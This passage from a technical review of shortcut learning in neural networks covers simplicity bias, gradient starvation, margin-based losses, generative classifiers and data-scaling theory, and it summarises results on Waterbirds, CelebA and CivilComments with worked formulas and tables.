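Linear networks can rely on shortcuts too. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied data that fall into clusters of unequal size, much as most waterbirds in Waterbirds are on water. In a simple case, where the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, a linear network trained with squared error gives the direction of cluster k a weight of size

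w_k = π_k m / (V + π_k m²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the examples, m is the distance of its centre from zero and V is the average variance within clusters. If m is 1 and V is 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.82 and a cluster with 5% gets 0.33. If V is close to zero, both weights are close to 1. The variance that the earlier proof assumes to be tiny is thus what makes the large cluster dominate.

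The two results are compatible, because Lim and colleagues calculate the best linear fit to the training data, while Hermann and colleagues subtract an optimal classifier's reliance on a feature from the network's. A linear network may rely on a shortcut because doing so improves its fit to the training data, and a nonlinear network can still rely on the shortcut more than an optimal classifier would. Lim and colleagues also find that the imbalance can persist when large outputs are penalized, so the maximum-margin effect of cross-entropy cannot be its only cause.

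### Simple features and complex ones

In the amplification experiments, the two features were equally simple, since a linear rule could recover either. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) instead varied how simple the features were in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They call a feature simpler if classifying by it takes a decision boundary with fewer straight pieces. For a linear feature, one class lies above zero and the other below, so one cut separates them. For a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands along a line, which takes four cuts.

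One of their datasets had 50 features, one linear and 49 with five slabs, and each feature predicted the label perfectly on its own. To see which features the trained networks used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values between examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling the other 49 together had almost no effect on their accuracy or confidence. Yet when the researchers removed the linear feature from the training data, the networks learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

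Four standard image networks were trained on pictures that each showed a handwritten digit next to a small photograph. Zeros always appeared with cars, and ones with trucks. All four networks used only the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time.

Networks still relied on the simple feature when it was the worse predictor. In another dataset, the linear feature predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, while each of the other features, which had seven slabs, always did. Six fully connected networks used only the linear feature and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, although they could have scored 100% by using any one of the others.

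Shah and colleagues prove a related result for a network with one hidden layer. After a few training steps, its weights on a linear feature are much larger than those on a 3-slab feature, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. The proof covers only the start of training, and few natural features differ this sharply. In Xiao and colleagues' background experiments, for instance, networks used the scenery but relied mostly on the object.

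### How one feature starves another

Simplicity bias describes which feature a network learns, but doesn't explain why the network fails to learn the others later. One possible reason is that a network learns from its errors, so a feature that removes the errors also removes the signal for learning other features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet, Pezeshki et al., 2018) called this "gradient starvation" and described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba et al., 2020) developed the theory for networks trained with cross-entropy.

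A classifier with two features is enough to show the process. Suppose it adds up two weighted features, both of which always point to the right label, but the first is four times as large as the second. Both weights start at zero. Under cross-entropy, each weight grows at the rate

dw_j/dt = (1 − p) · |x_j|

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the right label and |x_j| is the size of the feature, 4 or 1. Both weights share the factor 1 − p, which shrinks as the classifier improves. The table shows what happens. Training time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

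| Training time | Probability of the right label | Probability using only the weak feature's weight | Same, if the strong feature had never been there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 94% | 54% | 61% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 57% | 90% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 61% | 99% |

By time 10, the shared factor has fallen to 0.6%, and the weight of the weak feature has almost stopped growing. On its own, the weak feature would have reached 90% by then. The strong feature now contributes sixteen times as much to the score as the weak one, so the classifier will be wrong whenever the strong feature points to the wrong label in new data.

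Pezeshki and colleagues say one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the same examples. Like the kernel argument, the proof assumes a very wide network, and it covers only two classes and two features.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network to separate two groups of points that a straight line could not quite divide, and it learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. When they moved the groups just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them, the network used only horizontal position, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods of preventing overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

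They also trained networks on coloured digits. Colour matched the label for about 85% of the training images, while digit shape could predict at most 75% of the labels, because a quarter of them had been changed at random. After ordinary training, the networks were 23.7% accurate on a test set in which the link between colour and label was reversed. Colour was the better predictor in training, so this failure alone is not evidence that networks prefer features that predict less well.

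The evidence for starvation comes from an experiment in which the researchers added a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming fully confident about any example. Accuracy on the reversed test rose to 68.4%, although the network had still learned the colour. They chose the strength of the penalty using the test data, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for how well the penalty would work in practice.

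### Measuring difficulty in advance

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, measured how hard features were and then paired them in the same training images. Their measure, prediction depth, is the number of layers an image must pass through before its predicted class stops changing. They predicted the class at each layer from the training images whose internal representations were most similar.

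They then stacked pictures from two collections and trained a ResNet-18 on the pairs. The top half was the shortcut and the bottom half was the core feature, and both predicted the label perfectly in training. They blanked out the top half for the test. The table gives the average prediction depth of each half in brackets.

| Shortcut | Core feature | Accuracy without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
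| Photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.0% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.8% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.3% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.5% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Characters, one class with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.8% |

The network ignored the shortcut when it was harder than the core feature and relied on it when it was easier. Blanking half the image is an unusual change, but it barely reduced accuracy in the three cases with a hard shortcut, so it cannot explain the drop to chance in two of the others. The result in the last row is less certain because accuracy varied widely across the four runs.

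Murali and colleagues also found that easy shortcuts appeared in the early layers within the first two epochs (passes through the training data). Accuracy on ordinary validation images was above 98% in all six cases, so it did not reveal the shortcuts.

Another measure, from Lim and colleagues, compares a set of labels with the strongest patterns in a network's kernel. On Waterbirds and CelebA, labels based on the shortcut matched those patterns better than the true labels did. This evidence is weaker because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by looking at a trained network's predictions.

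### One explanation or several?

Simplicity bias concerns which feature a network learns first, and gradient starvation concerns why it then neglects the rest, so the two are compatible. But neither explains all the results. The features that Hermann and colleagues amplified needed no fewer cuts than the others, so a feature can be more available without being simpler in that sense. Hermann and colleagues also trained their networks with squared error, so the bias does not require cross-entropy. They object that "strength", as Pezeshki and colleagues define it, mixes predictivity with availability.

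The results on the dataset with the 95% feature are hard to explain by starvation alone. Starvation explains why learning slows once the errors are gone, but not what a network learns from the errors that remain. The examples that the linear feature got wrong should have kept supplying gradient for learning the slabs. But the networks fitted at least 98.4% of the training examples while scoring about 95% on new ones, which suggests that they memorised many of the exceptions instead.

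Researchers also disagree on what "simple" means. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists definitions based on the number of linear pieces, low frequencies, how few parameters a model needs, and how easily a feature can be read from an untrained network. Paren expects these to go together except in specially constructed examples. If so, the choice of definition may matter little in practice.

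### Architecture, initialisation or optimiser?

Recent experiments have traced the preference to several parts of the training set-up. Paren compared transformers with fully connected networks on features made of strings of bits. To use a feature, a network has to determine which half of the positions matter and whether they contain an odd number of ones. Longer strings make the feature less available, and random errors in the labels make it less predictive. Transformers handled low predictivity better than fully connected networks did, but handled low availability worse. The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so architecture may not be the only cause of the difference.

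In another of Paren's experiments, both kinds of network received five short features that were each right 60% of the time and a longer one that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both fitted nearly all the training data but had trouble using the perfect feature once it was 10 bits long, or 14 bits when the weak features were only two bits long. More data can change which feature a network selects. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains this change in terms of description length.

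The choice of activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, can affect which features a network prefers. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues (2025) found activation functions that shifted a network's preference between the digit and the photograph in pictures that combined the two. They conclude that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) doesn't inevitably produce simplicity bias. With enough training, though, the networks still came to rely mainly on simple features. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that the most useful amount of simplicity bias differs from task to task.

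Part of the bias may exist before training begins. In *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, Lai and Jin (2025) review work showing that ReLU networks with random weights already favour simple functions. They also cite experiments in which training without gradients matched the test accuracy of SGD. But equal accuracy on ordinary tests doesn't show that the networks learned the same features.

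The optimiser affects which features a network learns. Plain gradient descent takes larger steps where the gradient is larger, while Adam, a widely used alternative, rescales the step for each parameter. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, studied data in which horizontal position was enough to classify points fairly well, but adding vertical position could improve accuracy. They proved that gradient descent learns a straight boundary from horizontal position alone, while a simplified version of Adam uses both positions. In their experiments, Adam also did better than stochastic gradient descent on six datasets with spurious correlations, including Waterbirds and CelebA.

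That advantage does not hold for all data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines Muon, a newer optimiser used to train DeepSeek-V4. Muon makes all the directions in each update of a weight matrix equally strong. In simplified linear networks, gradient descent learns features one after another, starting with the strongest, whereas a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same rate.

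The researchers tested the consequences on handwritten digits, adding to each image a pixel whose position indicated the correct digit. When the pixel was faint, SGD learned the digit first and did better than Muon on images without the pixel. When the pixel was brighter, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better. Learning one feature at a time thus helped only while the shortcut was the weaker signal. These comparisons use each network's best score during training, and identifying when that score occurs requires test images without the shortcut.

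## Does the training objective cause shortcut learning?

Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts partly to discriminative training, which rewards a model only for telling the classes apart, and to cross-entropy in particular. Later work supports the weaker claim that changing the objective can greatly change how much a model relies on a shortcut. Other objectives don't reliably prevent shortcuts, however, and some reduce accuracy or take more computing time.

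### A perfect feature that the classifier neglects

A shortcut is often worth using on the training data, because the core feature is imperfect and the shortcut adds information. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, excluded this explanation by making the core feature perfect. In their data, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the shortcut z has the same value as y 90% of the time. The classifier receives

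x = [Bz, y, noise]

The second number is the label itself, so a classifier could get every example right using that number alone. B is a constant that amplifies the shortcut, and the noise is random and unrelated to the label. A linear rule can use either feature, so neither is simpler in Shah and colleagues' sense.

Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier with cross-entropy (logistic regression) on 1,000 examples with 300 dimensions and B = 10. It classified all the training examples correctly. When they reversed the correlation, so that the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, accuracy fell below 40%, worse than guessing. Even after 50,000 epochs, when the training loss had fallen to about one billionth, the classifier still did no better than chance under the reversed correlation.

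The classifier labelled about 90% of new examples correctly when the shortcut pointed to the right label, but only about 30% when it pointed to the wrong one. A classifier that relied mainly on the core feature would have got at least half of each group right. This one had learned the shortcut and then memorised the noise in the 100 or so training examples where the shortcut was wrong. It had only 300 weights for 1,000 examples, so excess parameters were not the cause.

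### Why a large margin favours the shortcut

A linear classifier computes a score f(x), and the sign of the score is its prediction. The margin of an example with label y (+1 or −1) is y · f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right. The cross-entropy loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training continues to increase the margins even after every prediction is right.

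*An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) reviews proofs that, if a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy moves towards the maximum-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every example a margin of at least 1.

Using the core feature alone takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squares is 1. Using the shortcut takes a weight of only 1/B, because the input already multiplies the shortcut by B. With B = 10, the squared weight is 0.01. The shortcut alone would give the exceptions a margin of −1, but the model can use the noise to correct them while adding little to the sum of squares. A noise vector with d entries has a squared length of about d, so adding a small multiple of an exception's noise vector to the weights raises that example's margin a lot and hardly affects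 the others.

Let b be the shortcut's share of the margin on ordinary examples, and 1 − b the core feature's share. The exceptions then have a margin of (1 − b) − b = 1 − 2b, which is 2b short of the required 1. To make up the difference for k exceptions, the classifier can add 2b/d times each one's noise vector, with the sign of its label. This adds (2b/d)² · k · d = 4b²k/d to the sum of squares, so the total to minimise is

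(1 − b)² + b²/B² + 4b²k/d

Setting the derivative to zero gives

b = 1 / (1 + 1/B² + 4k/d)

With 100 exceptions, 3,000 noise dimensions and B = 10, b is 1 / (1 + 0.01 + 0.133), or about 0.87. The sum of squares is 0.125, compared with 1 for the core feature alone. So 87% of the maximum-margin classifier's margin comes from a feature it doesn't need. The memorised noise doesn't help on new exceptions, and by the same arithmetic the classifier would get only about 1% of them right.

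This illustration ignores the overlap between noise vectors and does not reproduce the paper's run. With 100 exceptions in 300 dimensions, the overlap is considerable, and the formula gives b = 0.43, which wrongly implies that the core feature is stronger.

Puli and colleagues' theorem does allow for the overlap. It shows that the maximum-margin classifier gives the shortcut more influence than the core feature when fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions and d and B are large enough. However, the constants in the proof require more than five million dimensions per exception and a B in the thousands. Such constants are usually far larger than necessary, but because of them, the evidence for the effect at ordinary sizes comes from the experiments.

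The margin argument also explains why two standard remedies can fail. Giving the exceptions more weight in the loss does not change which classifier has the maximum margin, so it has little effect on a model that eventually fits every example. Penalising large weights can even favour an amplified shortcut, because the shortcut needs a smaller weight than the core feature. In a version with 800 dimensions, a very small penalty raised accuracy on the reversed test to about 50%, but larger penalties gave lower accuracy than no penalty.

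It may also resolve an apparent conflict with Hermann and colleagues, who found little shortcut bias in linear networks. Their inputs contained two features and no noise, so a linear network could not memorise the exceptions. They also trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy.

### Losses that stop rewarding large margins

A rule based only on the core feature gives every example in these data the same margin. Puli and colleagues prove the converse for the case with more examples than dimensions: a linear classifier with exactly equal margins must be using the core feature alone. They therefore tested four losses that favour uniform margins over large ones. The simplest adds a penalty on the squared score. For a margin m, it is

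loss = log(1 + e^(−m)) + λm²

With λ = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.2 and rises beyond it. A margin of 1.2 corresponds to a 77% probability, so a model trained this way will understate its confidence on examples it always gets right. Another loss uses a logarithmic penalty, and a third shrinks large margins before computing the cross-entropy. The last loss follows cross-entropy up to a threshold and then mirrors it, so larger margins increase the loss.

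On the artificial data, these losses raised accuracy on the reversed test to 100% or close to it within 5,000 epochs. Similarly, a small neural network with one hidden layer scored 100% with the new losses but below 40% with ordinary cross-entropy, even after 40,000 epochs.

The researchers then turned to familiar benchmarks. The table shows worst-group accuracy when they chose the training settings without any labels for the shortcut.

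| Loss | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Squared penalty | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 74.2% | 77.9% | 66.8% |
| Damped margin | 70.8% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Mirrored beyond a threshold | 76.7% | 74.5% | 66.0% |

All four losses beat ordinary cross-entropy on all three datasets, by about 5 to 19 points. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and cross-entropy's score on CelebA varied a good deal between them. The researchers also tuned the new losses separately for each class, because the classes differ in size.

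On CelebA, the choice of settings mattered about as much as the choice of loss. When the researchers chose the settings using a validation set with labelled groups, the score for ordinary cross-entropy rose from 57.5% to 72.8%, and the four new margin losses scored between 79.4% and 82.8%. Two other methods first train an ordinary model to find the likely exceptions. The better of them did about as well as the margin losses on CelebA and CivilComments, but both took two to nine times as long per epoch as ordinary training, while the margin losses took no longer.

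Part of the variation came from the learning rate and from weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. Different combinations changed ordinary cross-entropy's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. In the best run, both settings were large, and the loss was about 0.4 on both exceptions and ordinary examples. Puli and colleagues suggest that large settings make training unstable enough to keep the margins from growing, much as their losses do. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also links large learning rates to less reliance on shortcuts, but it analyzes the gradients from exceptions that the network gets wrong.

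These experiments also bear on gradient starvation, which Pezeshki and colleagues introduced the squared penalty to counter. Their proof assumes that different training examples are almost at right angles. That assumption fails badly in Puli and colleagues' data, where two examples with the same label and shortcut value have a dot product of about 101, plus noise. The penalty works anyway, and uniform margins explain why, but the basic process of starvation could still be occurring.

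### Shortcuts without large margins

Squared error is lowest when every example has a margin of exactly 1, so it favours uniform margins. In Puli and colleagues' data, with more examples than dimensions, minimising it would recover the core feature exactly, but only if that feature predicts the label perfectly and is free of noise.

In the clustered data that Lim and colleagues studied, no linear rule can give every example the same margin. The best fit favours the largest clusters, where the shortcut holds. They prove that as the squared penalty on a linear network grows, the boundary learned with cross-entropy approaches the one learned with squared error. If the squared-error boundary relies on the shortcut, no penalty strength will remove that reliance.

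Lim and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds with cross-entropy, squared error and penalised cross-entropy. All three versions matched the true labels on about 82% of test images and the "shortcut labels" on about 83%. Under the shortcut labels, an image counts as a waterbird only if it shows a waterbird on a water background. The one-point difference is weak evidence of a preference for the shortcut. The similarity of the scores across losses is more informative, because it contrasts with the gains that Puli and colleagues report. However, Lim and colleagues used a single penalty strength for both classes, while Puli and colleagues tuned theirs.

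The maximum-margin effect is therefore one sufficient cause of shortcut learning, and it applies most clearly when the input fully determines the label. Hair colour in CelebA comes close to meeting this condition. In CivilComments, people can disagree about whether a comment is toxic, so there may be no feature that predicts the label perfectly.

### Classifying by modelling the input

All the losses so far are discriminative, because they train a model to predict the label from the input, or p(y | x). A generative classifier learns the reverse, p(x | y), which is how probable an input is given each label. It then applies Bayes' rule:

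p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y)

Here p(y) is how common each label is. Suppose a photograph is three times as probable under "waterbird" as under "landbird". If the two classes are equally common, the probability that it shows a waterbird is 75%.

The reasoning behind the 2020 claim implies that a generative classifier should be less prone to shortcuts, because it has to account for the whole input. Li, Kumar and Pathak tested this prediction with modern generative models in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025).

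The image classifiers were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture, the model compresses it, adds random noise, and estimates that noise once for each possible label. It does this for 100 different samples of noise and predicts the label with the lowest average error. This works because a diffusion model removes noise better when it has the right description of the picture.

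For text, the researchers trained a small language model on comments, each with a special marker for its label at the start. The model learned to predict each word from the label and the preceding words. To classify a new comment, they tried each label and chose the one that made the comment most probable.

Li and colleagues compared these classifiers with classifiers trained in the ordinary way and with three methods designed to counter shortcuts. They trained all the classifiers from scratch and chose settings by accuracy on i.i.d. data, without using knowledge of the shortcut. In the table, "shifted" means worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, and accuracy at a new hospital for Camelyon17. For FMoW, a collection of satellite images, it means worst-region accuracy on images from a later period.

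| Benchmark | Ordinary, i.i.d. | Ordinary, shifted | Best of three remedies, shifted | Generative, i.i.d. | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

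The generative classifier had the best score under distribution shift on all five benchmarks, but the size of the gain varied widely. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 32.2% to 79.4%. On CelebA, it beat the best remedy, which only balanced the classes during training, by half a point. On CivilComments, it beat the same remedy by 3.3 points, but its i.i.d. accuracy was about ten points lower.

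### How much of the gain comes from the objective?

The Waterbirds gain is measured against a low baseline. Ordinary training scored only 32.2%, compared with about 70% in Puli and colleagues' experiments, probably because work on Waterbirds usually starts from a network already trained on ImageNet, while Li and colleagues started from random weights. However, the component that compresses images for their generative classifier was pretrained. When they replaced it with a simple compression learned from each dataset alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still almost 30 points better than ordinary training. On Camelyon17, the simpler compression raised accuracy at the new hospital from 90.8% to 93.8%.

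Size is another possible explanation, since the diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest image classifier had 26 million. But larger discriminative networks did no better than smaller ones on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and on FMoW only the first increase in size helped. Starting from ImageNet weights improved an ordinary classifier on CelebA but did not give it the same effective robustness.

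The most direct test of the training objective's effect used CivilComments. Li and colleagues trained the same transformer, with the same number of parameters, in three ways.

| What the model learns to predict | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The label from the comment | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The comment, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The comment from the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

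Choosing the label by how well it explained the comment helped prevent the shortcut. Learning to predict the text made no difference as long as the model still predicted the label from the comment. A model that has to represent the whole input can evidently still take a shortcut, because it can base the label on only part of what it has learned.

Even this result has another possible explanation. Most of the comments are not toxic, so a classifier that labels more comments toxic will lose average accuracy but do better on groups of toxic comments. The two accuracy figures cannot distinguish this change from a real reduction in reliance on the shortcut, but comparing the models when they label the same share of comments toxic would.

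Li and colleagues also measured the gradients during training, which show how much a model is still learning from each example. In the discriminative model, the gradient on ordinary examples soon vanished and the gradient on minority-group comments eventually faded too, while both persisted in the generative model. This fits the idea that a shortcut removes the learning signal. But a generative model can almost always make an example a little more probable, so a persistent gradient doesn't show that the model is learning the core feature.

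The generative classifiers showed effective robustness, meaning higher shifted accuracy than discriminative classifiers with the same i.i.d. accuracy, on CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon17. On Waterbirds and FMoW, their shifted accuracy matched that of discriminative classifiers with the same i.i.d. accuracy. The gain on Waterbirds, the largest in the table, is therefore about what one would expect from their higher i.i.d. accuracy.

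### When discriminative training does better

Li and colleagues tested when each approach does better, using artificial data much like Puli and colleagues'. The shortcut is again +B or −B and agrees with the label 90% of the time, but the core feature is now drawn from a bell curve centred on the label, with standard deviation σ. They compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), an old generative method that describes each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points, with different centres but the same spread for the two classes.

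When the features are independent within each class, LDA gives a feature the weight

weight = difference between the class averages / variance within a class

LDA gives the core feature a weight of 2/σ². For the shortcut, the class averages are ±0.8B and the variance is 0.36B², so the weight is 1.6B / 0.36B², or about 4.4/B. Multiplying this by the shortcut's value of ±B gives a contribution of about ±4.4 to the score, whatever B is. Amplifying the shortcut therefore doesn't change its contribution in LDA, but it reduces the weight norm that a maximum-margin classifier needs to use the shortcut.

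With σ = 0.15, the core feature typically contributes 89 to the score, about twenty times as much as the shortcut. This matches the experiments, in which LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples. Logistic regression needed thousands of examples to reduce its reliance on the shortcut. The two methods had similar i.i.d. accuracy, but LDA did much better on the exceptions.

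When Li and colleagues raised σ to 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both i.i.d. data and exceptions. They explain that generative classifiers favour consistently predictive features, and a noisy core feature is no longer consistently predictive. The formula supports this explanation, since the core feature's typical contribution falls to 5.6, only slightly more than the shortcut's 4.4.

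LDA also gives the shortcut too much weight, because it treats a feature with two possible values as a bell curve. A shortcut that is right 90% of the time should contribute log 9, or 2.2, to the score, but LDA gives it twice that. With unlimited data, LDA would be right on about 63% of exceptions, compared with 84% for the best i.i.d. classifier and 95% for the core feature alone. So a generative classifier can rely too much on a shortcut when its model of the data is wrong.

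Which approach does better also depends on the strength of the noise features. With 32 examples and about 1,000 dimensions, discriminative training did better on both i.i.d. and shifted data when the noise was weak, because there was little for it to memorise. Generative training usually did better on both when the noise was strong. At intermediate noise levels, discriminative training often did better on i.i.d. data and generative training on shifted data. Li and colleagues place their five benchmarks in these regions based on the results, so they have not yet shown that the scheme can predict which approach will do better on a new dataset.

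### Independent tests and costs

There is little independent evidence. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared generative and discriminative models on nine text classification datasets, again training every model from scratch. Their large generative language models did better than discriminative ones when training data were scarce, but worse with the full datasets.

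The generative language model was also more sensitive to damaged text than the large discriminative model. The researchers removed random words or word pieces until a model's score fell by 10%. This took removing 51.1% of them for the discriminative model, but only 37.8% for the generative one. When the researchers substituted random words instead, the figures were 32.2% and 28.9%. A text diffusion model, which learns to restore hidden words, withstood both kinds of damage better than either.

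Random damage doesn't test for shortcuts, because it doesn't reverse the link between a cue and the label. Kasa and colleagues also did not test distribution shift. Their results are still evidence against the view that generative classifiers are more robust in general. They cite one other test of shortcuts, which Stanley and colleagues ran on synthetic brain images, and say its results agree with those of Li and colleagues.

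The amount of computation a generative classifier needs depends mainly on the number of labels. Training one of Li and colleagues' diffusion models took about three days on a single graphics processor, and training a text model took up to two. But classifying one picture into two classes takes 200 passes through the diffusion model, while an ordinary classifier needs one. For FMoW, which has many more classes, Li and colleagues used 100 noise samples per class and then 400 more for each of the five most promising classes. They call the computation needed to use diffusion models this way "impractically high". Text models need only one pass per label, and running the labels in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the computation.

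## Do more data and larger models remove shortcuts?

More training data helps reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut only if the data contain enough examples where the shortcut fails. Larger vision models are more accurate than smaller ones on images with unusual backgrounds, but they still make more mistakes on these images than on images with common backgrounds.

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues wrote that shortcut opportunities "are by no means disappearing" as datasets grow by orders of magnitude. Even if a shortcut remains in the data, a model might stop using it, and a theory from 2026 predicts when this will happen.

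### The cheapest way to describe the labels

Marty and colleagues treat learning as data compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same pictures, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can transmit a rule for predicting the labels, followed by the corrections the receiver needs. If the rule assigns probability p to the right label, the correction takes −log₂ p bits, which is the cross-entropy loss in bits. An accurate rule therefore saves bits on every label but may take more bits to describe.

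According to the theory, a learner picks the rule with the lowest

total cost = L + N·D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is how many more bits per example the rule needs than the best possible predictor. The table works this out for three rules with invented values of L and D. The third rule also identifies the environment, meaning the source of the picture, such as a particular hospital, and uses whatever cues work there.

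| Rule | L | D | Cost for 1,000 examples | Cost for 10,000 | Cost for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.30 | 400 | 3,100 | 30,100 |
| Core feature | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,050 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Core feature and environment | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The core rule takes 900 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.25 bits per example, so it gives a shorter total description after 900 / 0.25 = 3,600 examples. The environment rule takes another 4,000 bits to describe and saves another 0.05 bits per example, so the learner switches to it after 80,000 examples. More data helps at first but then does harm, because the environment rule can fail at a hospital that supplied no training data.

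Neither switch is certain. If the shortcut predicted the label as well as the core feature did, it would still take 900 fewer bits to encode, however much data the learner had. If the core feature predicted the label perfectly, identifying the environment would not improve the learner's predictions.

### A test with coloured digits

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues measured L for each feature. They trained small networks on more and more examples in which only that feature was informative, and added up the extra loss on new examples until the networks had learned it. L is therefore large for a feature that takes many examples to learn. Measuring each feature separately before letting the features compete avoids the circular definition of "easy".

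The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5. In one set-up, the digit always predicted the right answer, while its colour predicted it 75% of the time. Networks trained on few examples relied on colour, and those trained on many relied on the digit.

In the other set-up, the researchers changed 15% of the labels at random, so the digit predicted only 85% of them. The images came from two equally common environments in which the colours had opposite meanings, so colour alone did not predict the label. Each image had a column of pixels showing one of 50 patterns found only in its environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment, and then the colour gave the label exactly. Networks trained on moderate amounts of data relied on the digit, but with more data they used the patterns and colour instead.

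Across many variations of these set-ups, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although real networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden switch. This is good evidence for the theory in small networks with clearly separate features. However, the helpful and harmful switches occurred in different datasets, and no network went from the shortcut to the core feature and then to the environment.

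Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data makes the core rule easier to learn, so that a model needs fewer examples to adopt it. But pretraining could make the environment rule easier to learn too. If it halved all three values of L in the table, the learner would adopt the core rule after 1,800 examples and abandon it after 40,000. The same applies to a larger model that learns everything from fewer examples. The environment is also sometimes easy to identify. Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital from most regions of an X-ray.

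### More examples or more exceptions

In the formula, collecting more data of the same kind increases N, while adding examples that contradict the shortcut increases the shortcut's D. The difference matters most when a shortcut has no exceptions, because its D is then zero and no increase in N can stop the learner from using it.

*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) shows that even a few exceptions to a shortcut planted in CIFAR-10 made a large difference to accuracy on clean images. The network scored 78.2% when the shortcut's correlation with the label was 0.5, 58.5% when it was 0.95, and 10.2% when it was 1.0, which is about chance for ten classes.

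Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, directly compared the two ways of adding data. They trained ResNet-50 networks to name two properties of an image, such as a digit and its colour, and tested them on combinations missing from the training set. In one experiment, each property had three values and each value appeared in only one combination, so every "3" might be red. Even with four times as many images, accuracy still fell by 60–80% on new combinations. This is an extreme case, because when every "3" is red and nothing else is, no number of images can show which property is the digit and which is the colour.

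Adding combinations worked much better. Networks that had seen fewer than 10% of the possible combinations did no better than chance on the rest. With 25–75% they reached 60–80% accuracy, and with more than 75% they exceeded 90% on most datasets. Accuracy also improved when Uselis and colleagues increased the number of values per property but kept the number of images fixed. They used the test images to choose the best version of each network, so these scores are somewhat optimistic.

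Large web datasets don't necessarily supply the missing combinations. Uselis and colleagues counted adjective-noun pairs in LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million captioned images, and found that most never occurred. A pair like "melted apple" is rare or absent.

Pooling datasets can create a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) argues that this happens in large robot datasets, which combine many smaller ones with little variety in each. If every smaller dataset has its own camera angle and its own tasks, a robot can infer the task from the angle and ignore its written instructions. The paper's analysis suggests that overlap between the smaller datasets weakens the correlation between angle and task. Similarly, the hospital became a useful cue for the pneumonia detector only when the training data came from more than one hospital system.

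### Networks trained on up to a billion images

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The models had been trained on between one million and about one billion images. Ninety people took the same tests, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second.

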